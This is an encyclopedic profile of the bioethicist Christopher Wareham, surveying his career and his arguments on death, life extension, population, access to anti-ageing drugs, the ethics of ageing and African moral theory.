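# Christopher Wareham: a philosopher's career and work in bioethics

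## Education, posts and early work, 2005 to today

Christopher Simon Wareham is a philosopher at the Ethics Institute of Utrecht University in the Netherlands. He works mainly in bioethics, the ethics of medicine and the life sciences. His largest subject is ageing and life extension, which means slowing, halting or reversing ageing so that people live longer. Much of this work centres on healthspan, the years a person spends in good health. He also writes on African ethics and its place in bioethics, and on whether artificial agents such as robots and AI programs could be persons. That last question concerns moral status, or how much a being counts morally for its own sake, and so what others owe it.

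### Degrees and posts

Wareham first studied in South Africa, where he submitted a master's thesis in philosophy at Rhodes University in February 2005, under Marius Vermaak. In 2009 he published under an affiliation with the School of Philosophy and Ethics at the University of KwaZulu-Natal. He then took a doctorate in Milan, on a programme in the foundations and ethics of the life sciences at the European School of Molecular Medicine and the University of Milan. His doctoral thesis is from the academic year 2011–2012.

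He went from Milan to the Steve Biko Centre for Bioethics at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits) in Johannesburg. The university's Faculty of Health Sciences had set up a bioethics discipline in 2000, and the centre dates its inauguration in its present form to 8 February 2007. Its staff advise national and provincial policymakers on bioethics, human rights and health law, and help build up research ethics elsewhere in Africa.

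Wareham later moved to Utrecht. The author note reprinted by the bookseller Abbey's for *The Cambridge Handbook of the Ethics of Ageing* (2022), which he edited, already lists him there. He remains affiliated with Wits University in Johannesburg, whose *Staff* page lists him as an honorary associate professor.

His rank at Utrecht University is less clear. In March 2026, one of the university's staff pages listed him as *universitair docent* (assistant professor) and another as *universitair hoofddocent* (associate professor). *Will billionaires be immortal?*, a university news item from about January 2023, described him as an assistant professor. The most likely explanation is that the university promoted him after that and did not update the older page, though neither staff page has a date that would confirm this.

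At Utrecht he teaches on the master's programme in applied ethics, and his courses include Ethical Theory & Moral Practice and one on ethics in the biomedical sciences. According to a 2024 Utrecht University vacancy notice, *PhD in Ethics*, he was also to supervise a four-year doctoral project, "Disrupting ageing", with Marcel Verweij and Naomi Jacobs. The project is about how new technology unsettles people's ideas of ageing and the stages of life.

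Wareham and Susan Hall examined Fabio Tollon's master's thesis at Stellenbosch University, *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind* (2019). Tollon argues that a machine could be a moral agent, a source of moral action, whether or not anyone owes it moral concern. Wareham had published on the moral standing of artificial agents in 2011.

### An unelected guardian of rights

*Liberal Aristocracy & the Limits of Democracy* (Wareham, 2005), his master's thesis, is a work of political philosophy. It starts from a tension between the liberal beliefs that citizens should make binding decisions democratically and that no majority may override certain rights. If voters decide which rights are protected, a majority can vote away a minority's rights, including its right to vote, but if a court decides, citizens lose their say over some of the laws that bind them. Wareham argues that a non-democratic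 body, such as a court, should be able to annul democratic decisions that infringe basic rights, an arrangement he calls Liberal Aristocracy. His examples include the death penalty and same-sex marriage, where he believed the law already went against the will of the majority.

Wareham has to show that an unelected body would protect rights better than voters would, and that using one is morally acceptable. On the first point, he begins with Plato's philosopher-rulers. He rejects them because their authority depends on knowledge of values that exist independently of human thought, and because Plato placed little value on liberal freedoms. But he takes from Plato three things that any defence of unelected power must supply: a basis for according rights, an authority to apply it, and a reason to think this authority is better qualified than all the other citizens combined. John Rawls, the American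 liberal philosopher, supplied the first two: values that all reasonable citizens could be expected to endorse, and the constitutional court. Wareham finds that neither Rawls nor the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gives a reason to think judges are better qualified than legislators.

Wareham argues that the judges should be moral experts. Adapting a definition from the philosopher Brad Hooker, he defines a moral expert as someone whose arguments, if people examined them carefully, would persuade the reasonable members of a particular society and bring their moral views together. Lay people can recognise such a person by track record, much as a client can judge an architect by her buildings without being able to design one. Judges are easy to assess in this way because they have to give reasons for their rulings. He argues that voters are less reliable. Condorcet gave a mathematical argument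 that citizens who vote for the common good will probably be right about it, but Wareham thinks its assumptions are implausible.

On the remaining issue, legitimacy, defenders of democracy say that only democratic procedures support public deliberation, secure citizens' consent and recognise them as equals. Wareham denies all three claims. He thinks the liberal values behind them justify democracy no more than they justify his court.

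Wareham's argument depends mostly on the idea of a moral expert, which may not be able to support it. His definition refers to a particular society so that a moral relativist could accept it. But in a society whose reasonable members do not hold liberal values, such an expert has no evident reason to protect liberal rights. Relying on a track record is also difficult, because someone must judge which past rulings deserved agreement, and reasonable people differ on the hard cases. In a footnote, Wareham presumes that selection committees of reasonable people with enough time and training would do the judging. He acknowledges that he has not shown sitting judges to be moral experts and only thinks it likely that they are to a large degree. His argument therefore justifies an ideal court, and real courts only to the extent that they resemble it.

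### Whether death harms the person who dies

By 2009 he had turned to a question much closer to his later work, whether death can benefit or harm the person who dies. The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that it cannot, because only experiences of pleasure or pain can benefit or harm a person, and death involves no experiences. One reply is to reject Epicurus's hedonism, the view that pleasure and pain are all that matter, and to say, for instance, that a thwarted desire harms someone who never learns of it. Wareham does not rely on this reply in *Deprivation and the See-saw of Death* (2009). He reasons that an answer that works even on Epicurus's terms will hold across more ethical theories.

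He defends the deprivation account, which Thomas Nagel, Fred Feldman and Ben Bradley had developed. On this account death is bad because of the good experiences it prevents, just as a vaccination is good because of the disease it prevents. The size of the harm comes from a subtraction:

value of an event for a person = value of her actual life − value her life would have had without the event

Wareham's example is a man called Hansel, whose life contains 70 units of hedonic good when he dies. If he had not died then, it would have contained 100. His death is therefore worth 70 − 100 = −30 to him.

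The subtraction answers an objection from Harry Silverstein, who held that nobody can compare being alive with being dead, because the time when Hansel is dead has no value at all, not even zero. If he is right, the see-saw of the title, on which death sinks in value as continued life rises, fails because death has no value to compare with life's. Following Feldman, Wareham replies that the comparison is between two whole lives, so nobody has to assign a value to the years when Hansel is dead.

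A harder test is the case of Gretel, whom a bus hits and kills instantly at the age of twenty. The account compares her actual life with the most similar life in which that death does not happen. But in that life, it seems, the bus still hits her and she dies a few seconds later. This would mean that her death deprives her of only a few seconds of life, which is absurd. Jeff McMahan had responded by listing the criteria people seem to use to choose a comparison, such as excluding the cause of death as completely as possible. Wareham objects that McMahan only describes how people choose and gives no reason to think they are right.

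Wareham keeps the most similar life and changes the description of the death. If the event is the final haemorrhage, removing it gains Gretel almost nothing. If it is her being killed at twenty by a bus, removing it removes the bus too, and she probably has decades ahead of her. This is a neat repair, but someone must still choose the description. Wareham chooses the broad one because it is the one "we are interested in", and he grants in a footnote that others may be correct. That is close to what he faulted in McMahan. He does gain something, since there is only one correct answer once a speaker has fixed the description.

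Wareham then supposes that an autopsy finds Gretel had an aneurysm that would have killed her within a week. The bus therefore deprived her of only a week of life, though most people would still call her death a terrible loss. Wareham accepts that she lost only a week through this particular death, and says the intuition is about a different question, how bad it is to die young. If a rescuer could save either Gretel or Pierre, a man of similar age with no aneurysm, Gretel's smaller loss would be a reason to save Pierre.

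The last objection is that if being worse off than one might have been is a harm, then a lottery seriously harms everyone who fails to win. Some philosophers reply that losing is no harm because winning was never likely. Wareham rejects this reply because pilots in the Battle of Britain were very likely to die, and their deaths still harmed them. He suggests instead that a hedonist can count the fairness of the draw as a good, because fairness brings pleasure or prevents pain, and that this good cancels the loss. This is the least convincing step in the paper, because the benefit one loser gets from a fair draw would have to equal what the jackpot would have done for her.

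### The doctorate and its method

In his doctorate, Wareham made it his official method to accept his opponents' ethics and dispute their other claims. In *Towards Longer Lives*, Wareham (2012) asks what lengthening human life by calorie restriction, or by drugs that mimic it, would mean for individuals and societies. Calorie restriction means eating far fewer calories without becoming malnourished, and it has lengthened rodents' lives by up to 60 per cent. Few people could keep to such a diet, so researchers were looking for a drug with the same effects. The main candidates were rapamycin, which transplant patients take to suppress the immune system, the diabetes drug metformin, and resveratrol, a compound found in red wine.

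He had three supervisors. Giuseppe Testa is a molecular biologist who, according to The Future of Science's profile *Giuseppe Testa*, co-founded the doctoral programme in 2006 to join the life sciences with the humanities. Marco Giorgio worked on the same Milan research campus. John Harris, of the University of Manchester, had already argued in print against a moratorium on life-extension research. The thesis also combines disciplines, starting with biology, mainly whether the animal results would carry over to humans, before turning to individual welfare and to social effects such as fairness and population. Wareham concludes that such drugs could be good for individuals and societies.

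In a September 2011 workshop abstract, *Policy Implications of an Existing Means of Substantial Life Extension*, Wareham complained that philosophers usually lumped life extension together with other enhancements and dwelt on unlikely possibilities such as immortality. He wanted to avoid this approach, and a real intervention with decades of laboratory data gave him facts to argue from.

Wareham calls his method "compatibilism", which here has nothing to do with the debate about free will. On his account, an argument in applied ethics combines a moral premise with a factual one to reach a practical conclusion. He gives the example that a person should do what makes her healthy, eating vegetables makes her healthy, and so she should eat vegetables. When people object to life extension, Wareham accepts their moral premises and challenges only their facts and logic. He wants to know whether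 longer lives are compatible with what the objectors value.

He gives two reasons for working this way. First, disputes about values seldom end, so a conclusion that fits many sets of values is more likely to win agreement. He borrows Rawls's phrase "overlapping consensus" for this. Second, facts are sometimes easier to change than values. Philosophers argued for years over whether it is wrong to destroy embryos for stem cell research. Then biologists learned to make comparable stem cells from ordinary body cells, so stem cell research no longer had to destroy embryos. He hoped that ethical work on ageing might likewise show biologists which facts to change, such as how long people are ill late in life.

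Compatibilism works best on objections about the effects of slowing ageing, such as boredom or overpopulation. An objector who thinks slowing ageing is wrong in itself offers no factual premise to dispute. The stem cell case also shows the method's limit, because the new cells gave researchers an alternative to destroying embryos without answering the argument against destroying them.

Wareham himself points to a different weakness, that his facts may turn out to be false. Nobody knew whether calorie restriction would slow ageing in humans, or whether any true mimetic existed. Under his working definition, a mimetic must have all the effects of calorie restriction except those that come solely from eating less, and he says that none of the current candidates met that standard. This definition lets him draw on some eighty years of research into the diet, but it also means that he is assessing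 an idealised drug. A real drug's side effects, which he says he cannot take into account, would need a separate assessment.

### Synthetic biology and the precautionary paradox

Wareham brought the same interest in uncertain facts to synthetic biology, the engineering of new biological systems, in work with Cecilia Nardini. She has a degree in physics and a doctorate in the foundations and ethics of the life sciences, according to Argumenta's author page *Cecilia Nardini*. Campaigners wanted regulators to apply the precautionary principle, which tells them to act against a threat of grave harm even without proof that the harm will come. But every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some minute chance of catastrophe, so the principle seems to forbid everything. Wareham's supervisor had used this difficulty to attack the principle in Harris and Holm (2002), *Extending Human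 Lifespan and the Precautionary Paradox*, which pointed out that a cautious pause in genetic research on sickle cell disease would itself leave thousands to die. Wareham and Nardini (2015), in *Policy on Synthetic Biology*, try to rescue the principle by proposing that deliberation set a threshold of probability below which regulators may disregard a danger. A Bayesian method, which revises probabilities as evidence comes in, would supply the estimates to compare with that threshold. Sune Holm (2019), in *Precaution, threshold risk and public deliberation* (not the Søren Holm who wrote with Harris), doubts on epistemic grounds that public deliberation is a sound way to set the threshold. He also objects that the proposal judges whether a risk is acceptable by its probability alone. This second objection is the more damaging, because the fear about synthetic biology is largely a fear about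 scale, and a single threshold treats a one-in-a-million chance of a hundred deaths the same as a one-in-a-million chance of a hundred million. A threshold that became stricter as the potential harm grew would meet the objection, but the people deliberating would then have to agree on how much worse one catastrophe is than another, as well as on how likely each one is.

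## Ageing and longer lives, 2012 to 2024

Wareham's case for longer lives begins with rodents that lived up to 60 per cent longer on a restricted diet. In a later chapter of his doctoral thesis, he puts the largest gain at 50 per cent, in animals that ate 60 per cent less than their controls. From the rodent data, he estimates that people who ate 60 per cent less from about age 16 would live to 100 on average, rather than 78. Starting at 39 would add fewer than ten years, and starting at 62 would add none. Since a drug might match the strictest diet, he takes an average life of 100 years as the upper limit for his ethical arguments.

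Some biologists doubted that humans would gain as much as mice. They reasoned that a starving animal lives longer because it diverts energy from reproduction to repairing its body, and that humans spend much less of their energy on reproduction than mice do. Wareham replies that naked mole rats have very large litters and still live for up to 28 years, and that rodents coming off a restricted diet had gained both fertility and lifespan. These cases are evidence against the proposed trade-off, but they do not show that humans would gain as much.

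In 2026 the benefit to humans was still only a possibility. Han and de Magalhães (2026), in *The ethics case for longevity science*, wrote that research had shown ageing to be malleable, so it might be possible to delay chronic disease and extend healthspan. That is a much weaker claim than the twenty extra years in Wareham's figures, and he had warned that such a drug's effect on lifespan would probably remain uncertain until people taking it had already lived longer.

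### Boredom, fear and loneliness

The philosopher Larry Temkin wrote that at 53 he was already more jaded than his son, and wondered whether anything would still excite him if he lived forever. Wareham answers that many pleasures survive repetition and some increase with it; for example, he likes table tennis more now that he is better at it. When people tire of an activity, they can stop, and they usually enjoy it again later.

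He also uses a distinction from psychology between situational boredom, boredom with a particular thing, and habitual boredom, a general malaise that can ruin a life. Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa had argued that habitual boredom comes mostly from failing to form and achieve goals. Wareham admits in a footnote that the study behind this claim had only six subjects. His argument does not depend on their claim, because twenty or thirty more years are too few for anyone to run out of things to do. But this reply works only for modest extensions, and he did not turn to much longer lives until 2025.

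Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council, worried instead that healthier old people would fear death more, because he thought the illnesses of old age reconcile people to dying. Wareham replies that calorie restriction slows ageing without shortening the period of illness at the end of life, so the gradual decline would still come. However, he ends the thesis by urging biologists to look for ways to shorten that period. If they succeeded, Kass's objection would apply again. Wareham would then need his other reply, that fear is unlikely to outweigh everything good in the added years, but he does not develop it.

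Wareham concedes most to the worry that a mind could age inside a young body. Michael Hauskeller had suggested that simply living for a long time makes people feel old, because their losses accumulate. Wareham points out that some young adults feel old, and that old people report being happier than young people do, so time alone cannot be the cause. Interviews with people who felt old linked the feeling to poor health, dependence on others and the deaths of people they loved. Slower ageing should help with the first two but not with bereavement, and Wareham thinks many people would refuse a drug that slowed ageing if they expected to outlive everyone they knew.

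In *Life Extension and Mental Ageing* (2012), Wareham concludes that life-extending drugs would probably slow the ageing of the brain but might not slow psychological ageing, which makes a longer life less desirable unless society changes considerably. One such change would be to distribute the drugs widely, so that friends aged slowly together. In *Genome Editing for Longer Lives* (2020), he discusses the loneliness that might follow if gene editing extended the human lifespan. Wide distribution would help less with gene editing, because parents who had an embryo edited could not give the same change to the child's older relatives.

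### Too many people or too few

Wareham tested the fear of overpopulation using a computer model he designed with a colleague, Fridolin Gross. In the model, the risk of death rises with age, but more slowly for people on the drug. Each person has one child on average, so the population replaces itself. Slowed ageing raised the population from 10,000 to about 12,500, where it levelled off because the postponed deaths eventually happened. If people had more children than this, the population would reach any environmental limit sooner, though Wareham thinks not much sooner.

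In the thesis he calls the effect on population significant, but argues that births matter more and that nobody regrets the fall in infant mortality, even though it increased the population enormously. He goes further in *Slowed ageing, welfare, and population problems* (2015), judging slowed ageing highly unlikely to cause overpopulation. The model better supports the thesis's more cautious claim, because a quarter more people is a large increase for a planet whose resources are already under strain.

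Peter Singer had raised the opposite problem, that if the planet can hold only so many people at once, longer lives mean that fewer people will ever exist. On total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise the sum of welfare across everyone who ever lives, this could make the world worse even though each life is better. Singer imagined a drug that prolonged only the years from middle age onwards. Wareham redoes the calculation for a drug that slows ageing from early on, capping the population at one million for 400 years and counting a healthy year as 1 and a year of declining health as 0.5.

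| | Healthy years per life | Generations in 400 years | Total healthy years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 65 + (15 × 0.5) = 72.5 | 5 | 362.5 million |
| Drug | 80 + (20 × 0.5) = 90 | 4 | 360 million |
| Drug, with a milder decline | 80 + (20 × 0.6) = 92 | 4 | 368 million |

On Wareham's first assumptions, the population on the drug has 2.5 million fewer healthy years than the population without it. He then argues that counting a declining year as 0.5 is too pessimistic for people on the drug, because the worst illness usually comes in the last year or so of life, which is a smaller part of twenty years than of fifteen. At 0.6, the population on the drug has 5.5 million more healthy years. But he changes the figure only for people on the drug. If it were 0.6 for everyone, the population without the drug would total 370 million and still have more. Some difference between the groups is reasonable,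 and a small one would be enough, since the totals are equal when drug users' declining years count as about 0.53. He is therefore right that the result is too close to settle the matter.

Longer lives alone also do not raise the sum. With the population capped at one million, people live 400 million years in total whether or not they take the drug, so the drug raises the sum only if they spend a larger share of those years in good health.

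Wareham adds that withholding the drug would harm real people, who would die sooner, whereas never existing harms nobody. A total utilitarian would reject this distinction, so here he departs from his usual compatibilism.

### Who should get the drug

The objection Wareham takes most seriously is that the rich would get the drug and live even longer. The gap in healthy life is already wide. In an essay for general readers, Wareham (2017) put the difference in life expectancy between richer and poorer US counties at around fifteen years. He agrees that a free market would widen such gaps. Even if the drug were cheap, poorer people might have no money to spare for it or might not hear about it. Defenders of the drug expect it to reach poorer people eventually, but earlier health advances took almost two centuries to noticeably benefit whole populations.

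People who make this objection sometimes conclude that governments should ban life extension. In his 2016 article on the fair distribution of healthspans, Wareham complains that they pay little attention to the drawbacks of a ban, according to the abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers. His thesis lists several drawbacks. Sellers already offer supposed life-extending drugs over the internet, a black market would be dangerous, and the rich could travel to countries without a ban. A ban would also deny people a treatment for cancer or heart disease because it might make them live too long. Above all, a ban would do nothing for those who already die early.

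He therefore favours providing the drug through public health services. In rich countries this would help many of the worse off, because heart disease and cancer cause more than half of deaths before 65 in Europe. It would also help in poorer countries, since chronic diseases make up half of all ill health in the 23 countries where most of the developing world's deaths from them occur. But Wareham accepts that the drug would do little for healthspan in a country such as Swaziland (now Eswatini), where many people died of HIV/AIDS and other infections, often in infancy.

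It is harder to say whether a health service could afford to give the drug to everyone. Wareham argues that healthcare costs are highest shortly before death, so a drug that postpones death also postpones the largest bills. This argument leaves out the price of the drug. On his figures, each user gains 17.5 healthy years, but users have to start at about sixteen and take the drug for some 84 years to live to 100 on average. Each extra healthy year therefore requires nearly five years' supply. If the drug cost €100 a year, each extra healthy year would cost about €480, which is very cheap. If it cost €10,000 a year, that figure would be €48,000, and a country with 50 million users would spend €500 billion annually, starting decades before most of the benefits arrived.

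Universal provision is therefore plausible for a cheap drug. The obvious candidate is metformin, which British doctors have prescribed for diabetes since 1958, though Wareham doubts that it extends life as much as calorie restriction does. If the drug were expensive, a health service would have to choose who gets it. It could follow the "fair innings" principle, under which everyone is entitled to a normal span of healthy life and those who will fall short of it get priority. Wareham thinks this could work but recognises that it might be harsh. A health service might refuse the drug to a diabetic because it would extend her life beyond the normal span. It would also have to predict who was likely to die early, perhaps using their income, race or genes. His supervisor John Harris thought that discriminating by life expectancy was as unwarranted as discriminating by race. Wareham does not choose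 between fair innings and Harris's view in the thesis, so he makes a much stronger case against both a ban and a free market than for any particular way a health service with limited money should distribute the drug. He argued against rationing care by age in a 2015 article, *Youngest first? Why it's wrong to discriminate against the elderly in healthcare*.

### The ethics of ageing as a field

In *What is the ethics of ageing?* (2018), Wareham proposed treating these problems as a new field, the ethics of ageing. Ethicists had long had separate fields for procreation and the environment but none for ageing, which he considered arguably more fundamental than procreation. He divided the new field into "right ageing" and "good ageing", and the bioethics news site BioEdge quotes his definitions of both in its report *New kid on the block*. "Right ageing" covers the duties and rights that people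 have as ageing persons, such as whether an older patient should ever give up a treatment so that a younger one can have it, or whether forced retirement wrongs the people made to retire. "Good ageing" concerns well-being, including which goods and harms matter most to an ageing person and which virtues help people flourish as they age.

Wareham wanted the ethics of ageing to cover more than dementia, healthcare costs and dying. People age throughout their lives, so the field includes midlife crises as well as nursing homes. Its questions about rights and wellbeing overlap in practice. Forced retirement, for instance, may violate a worker's rights and also take away much of what made her life go well.

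Wareham then edited *The Cambridge Handbook of the Ethics of Ageing* (2022), which the publisher describes as the first book-length attempt to survey the subject. It has eighteen chapters in three parts. The first part, on ageing and the good life, opens with a chapter by Jeff McMahan, whose account of the badness of death Wareham had criticised in 2009. It also has chapters by Christine Overall on whether ageing is good and David DeGrazia on facing ageing and death in a partly Stoic spirit. In the second part, on morality, Thaddeus Metz writes about African and East Asian views of ageing, Nancy Jecker about life-extending treatment for people with dementia, and L. W. Sumner about rational suicide among the elderly. In the third, on society, Axel Gosseries writes about justice between people whose lives differ in length, Daniel Halliday and Tom Parr about alternatives to mandatory retirement,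 and John K. Davis about whether life extension is desirable and moral.

Wareham's own chapter is on the "U-curve" of happiness, the finding that people tend to be happier in youth and old age than in between. He has used it to argue against the common belief that old age is miserable, though he told Utrecht University that the finding needs many qualifications.

### How long to aim for

In 2014 the American bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel published an essay, "Why I Hope to Die at 75". According to a later reply, *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, Emanuel held that people decline so much after that age that their remaining years burden them and those who love them. Wareham (2021), in *Between hoping to die and longing to live longer*, finds this unconvincing as a reason to hope for death at 75. But he thinks the essay raises a distinction that writers on life extension had overlooked, between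 how good it would be to live longer and how good it is to aim at living longer.

The answers can differ because of how people's minds work and how a life is structured. A woman of fifty might be glad to reach 95 but still do better to plan as though she will live to 80, so that she writes the book or makes the journey while she is sure she can. Wareham concludes that there are weak reasons, which other considerations can outweigh, for basing at least some important plans on a moderate lifespan. This conclusion is modest, but it adds to the deprivation account he defended in 2009, which can be used to assess what a person loses by dying at a given time but not how long she should plan to live.

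### Cryonics, a vaccine against ageing and assisted death

Some people hope to escape death by cryonics, in which a company stores a legally dead body in liquid nitrogen so that future technology might revive it. In a paper for the Journal of Medical Ethics, Wareham and Robin Hillenbrink ask how this affects the people left behind. In *Grieving those frozen between life and death*, Hillenbrink (2023) describes the Thai family, featured in a documentary, whose story prompted the paper. They had their two-year-old daughter preserved after she died of brain cancer, and neither her father nor her brother could accept that she was dead. One case cannot show how common this difficulty is, but the risk is plausible because mourners normally have to accept that a death is final.

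In a chapter in *A Vaccine for the Pandemic of Aging?*, Wareham and Garcia-Barranquero (2023) treat ageing as though it were a pandemic and imagine a vaccine against it. They grant that ageing clearly differs from COVID-19 but argue that it calls for similar urgency.

Wareham has also written about assisted death in Portugal, where the Constitutional Court rejected a draft law in 2021 but held that the right to life does not rule out assisted death. In *Not intrinsically unconstitutional*, Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Wareham (2024) defend the court on that point against four arguments from Portuguese Catholics. One is that nobody can give up the right to life because all other rights depend on it. They answer that a patient who asks for help to die waives the right without losing it, just as a patient who refuses life-saving treatment does. In *Probing Key Concepts of Medically Assisted Death*,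 Cordeiro-Rodrigues, Wareham and Ribeiro (2025) argue that the court was nonetheless broadly right to reject drafts whose terms were too vague. Parliament passed a law in 2023. In April 2025, according to The Portugal News (2025), the court found six of the law's rules unconstitutional but left almost all the others in place.

### Billionaires who live longer

Wareham's work reached its widest audience through his argument about billionaires living longer. He featured in a Financial Times article on anti-ageing start-ups in December 2022, and within weeks the Daily Mail, Popular Mechanics and others had run stories about his concerns. He argued on Utrecht University's website that the rich are likely to get life-extending treatments first, that longer lives give their wealth more time to compound, and that wealth buys political influence. At a 5 per cent annual return, for example, twenty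 more years would turn €1 billion into about €2.65 billion.

He had been much less worried in 2012. In his thesis he considered the fear that longer lives would keep dictators in power, and dismissed it as "irredeemably unjustified" because a longer-lived Nelson Mandela, and many other good people, could do enough good to outweigh the dictators' harm. A decade later he saw "disturbing possibilities" in a society where the very old were far richer than the young. The newer argument is stronger because it relies only on ordinary investment returns and lobbying, not on anyone being evil. But a fortune can keep compounding in the hands of heirs after its owner dies, so a longer life mainly delays the tax and division that come with the owner's death.

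Wareham's first remedy is to give less privileged people similar access to the treatments. He also suggests that countries may need reforms to protect democracy, such as limits on campaign spending, and should consider more radical ideas, including the limits on personal wealth proposed by his Utrecht colleague Ingrid Robeyns. Equal access would narrow the gap in healthspan but do little about compounding wealth, because a billionaire who lives to 120 grows just as rich even if everyone else lives that long. Limits on wealth and campaign spending address that problem directly, and the case for them does not depend on anyone living longer.

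## African ethics in bioethics, 2017 to 2025

In his work on ageing, Wareham usually argued from values his opponents already held, and most of them were European or American. From 2017 he also argued that moral philosophers took their values from too few places, and he began to ask what African moral ideas could add to bioethics. He read those ideas critically and rejected one of the best known.

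### Communal relationships and personhood

The most important African-derived theory in this work is Thaddeus Metz's, which develops ubuntu, an idea often summed up in southern Africa by the saying that a person is a person through other persons. Metz centres his theory on communal relationships, which combine identity and solidarity. People share an identity when they live a common way of life and think of themselves as a "we". They show solidarity when they care about each other's good and act accordingly. A football crowd can share an identity without much solidarity, and an anonymous donor can show solidarity with people whose way of life she does not share. Metz holds that an act is right if it respects people's capacity for communal relationships.

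Theories of this kind tend towards partiality, the view that people should favour their family or close community. *Epistemic justice, African values and feedback of findings in African genomics research* summarises this view as "the closer the relationship, the stronger the obligation".

African philosophers also use the word "person" in a way that can puzzle outsiders. Wareham (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood*, distinguishes threshold personhood from perfectionist personhood. Threshold personhood is the minimum a being must meet to have the high moral status that humans normally have, with rights such as the right to life. Perfectionist personhood is moral excellence, which people attain to varying degrees over their lives. Wareham illustrates it with a story in which President Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia met the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher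 and said that she was "truly a person". Kaunda meant this as high praise, but it confused his guests because, in Western usage, it meant only that she was human.

Nobody loses threshold personhood by having a bad character. Wareham knows of no philosopher who thinks people must be excellent to have rights, and he notes that African theories include strong duties to help people improve.

The Ghanaian philosophers Kwasi Wiredu and Kwame Gyekye disagreed about whether personhood comes in degrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person*, Wiredu held that it does for the Akan people of West Africa. On his account, an Akan adult becomes more of a person by raising healthy children, meeting obligations to relatives and taking part in community work. Everyone keeps a basic dignity and unconditional rights, but people who achieve more also gain privileges.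 Gyekye replied that people acquire status and character in this way, but that a human being is a person "whatever his age or social status".

With disputes like this in mind, Wareham uses "African" and "Western" to mean only that ideas come from those regions and are probably more common there. He does not claim that either region has a moral consensus, or that nobody in one region has had ideas typical of the other.

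### A duty to explore

Many writers had complained that ethical theory neglects African morality, but Wareham thought that few had argued that the neglect was unjustified. In *A Duty to Explore African Ethics* (2017), he argues that this neglect conflicts with ethical values and with epistemic values, which concern getting at the truth. He concludes that moral theorists have a duty to engage with and actively explore African moral ideas. The duty applies to researchers who describe what people believe as well as to philosophers who ask what is right.

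An undated draft, apparently an early version of the paper, sets out the reasoning at length. In *Exploring diverse ethics*, Wareham begins with the epistemic argument. Philosophers often test a moral theory by asking whether its verdicts match widely shared intuitions. But they have little evidence that Africans share those intuitions, and a theory built from African ideas might match everyone's intuitions better. Philosophers should therefore be less confident in their current theories. Wareham adds that sub-Saharan Africans have more genetic diversity than the rest of the world combined, and that their moral ideas might be as varied. The analogy is weak, since moral ideas spread and change quite differently from genes, but his argument does not need it. The argument requires only that few people have studied African moral ideas.

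The draft then gives three ethical arguments. The first starts from John Stuart Mill, who wrote that silencing an opinion robs humanity either of a truth or of the clearer understanding that comes from confronting an error. Wareham extends this from a duty not to suppress opinions to a duty to seek them out. The second appeals to epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wrongs such as giving people less credit than they deserve because of prejudice. His example comes from Barry Hallen, who wrote that scholars had shown little interest in how African languages handle knowledge because they presumed that African thought was too unsystematic to be worth studying. The third concerns South Africa, where student protests had expressed black students' and staff members' alienation from their universities. Wareham observes that the country's constitution refers often to freedom,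 equality and dignity but never to ubuntu, so institutions were trying to become more representative by a standard that was itself unrepresentative.

The epistemic argument and the argument from Mill apply equally to any neglected tradition. Nobody could explore them all, so a theorist needs some reason to start with Africa. The argument from alienation provides one, but mainly for people who work in African institutions. Philosophers elsewhere have a weaker and more general duty to look beyond the usual sources.

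Wareham recommends exploring African moral views with Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others. It explains moral disagreement by the different weight people give to a few basic concerns, or foundations: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and, in a later addition, liberty. Its supporters expect to find more foundations outside the West. But a questionnaire built around the existing ones could lead researchers to fit African answers into them and miss the new ideas Wareham hopes to find. He accepts that the theory gives only a rough picture and would combine it with anthropology and other methods.

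He also accepts that mapping people's beliefs cannot show which of them are right. One method he suggests for judging them is debunking, which means showing that an intuition has a cause unlikely to lead to the truth. Omotoso (2025) uses the published paper's definition of African ethics, as a field concerned with "moral concepts derived and derivable from African people", in arguing for an African feminist ethics.

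### Favouring one's own

In the same year Wareham used a debunking argument against partiality. According to the abstract of his paper on PhilPeople, African theorists tend to count partiality as an advantage because impartial theories seem to imply that it is unethical to save a family member before a stranger. Metz makes a similar point about medicine. Most people think health workers should favour the patients they are directly responsible for, and Metz can explain this by the relationship they already have with those patients.

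Wareham replies that impartial theories can explain such intuitions too. An impartial theorist might say, for instance, that patients generally do better when each has a doctor who puts that patient first, much as children do better when their parents put them first. *Rethinking benefit sharing in collaborative human genetic research from an Afrocommunitarian perspective* relies on a partial theory but grants that utilitarians may reach the same conclusions. If so, these cases do not favor Metz's theory over impartial ones.

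It also faces difficulties when there is not enough treatment for everyone who needs it. In Ghana, according to Jecker and Atuire, a dialysis session costs roughly $50 to $65, and 80 per cent of patients with chronic kidney disease earn less than $125 a month. At the usual three sessions a week, a month's treatment costs $650 to $845. The country had eight kidney specialists and 103 working dialysis machines for about 30 million people.

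Suppose a Ghanaian hospital has one free place and a single doctor decides who gets it. Ama has been her patient for years and would gain two years of life. Kofi is a stranger from another district and would gain eight. If the doctor is impartial and wants to save as many years as possible, she chooses Kofi. On Metz's theory, she has some duty to Kofi but a stronger one to Ama, so the answer depends on how much the relationship counts. Kofi still gets the place if each of Ama's years counts double (eight to four), but Ama gets it if each counts five times (ten to eight). The doctor cannot work out which number to use from the idea of a communal relationship.

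The effects are worse if every doctor chooses this way. People who have a regular doctor, or a doctor in the family, are likely to be better off than people who do not, so the free places would tend to go to those who already had the best care. Wareham objects that blanket partiality has troubling consequences for justice in sharing out medical resources, and this could be one of them.

Metz's theory has some defence here. Msibi (2019), in *Ubuntu and Corruption*, a master's report at Wits, uses the theory to condemn nepotism in the public sector, while allowing that people may help relatives with their own money. A doctor who allocates a public place acts as an official, so she should set her tie to Ama aside. This gives the right result, but a defender of Metz who argues this way must require officials to treat citizens impartially, and so must accept much of Wareham's point about allocation.

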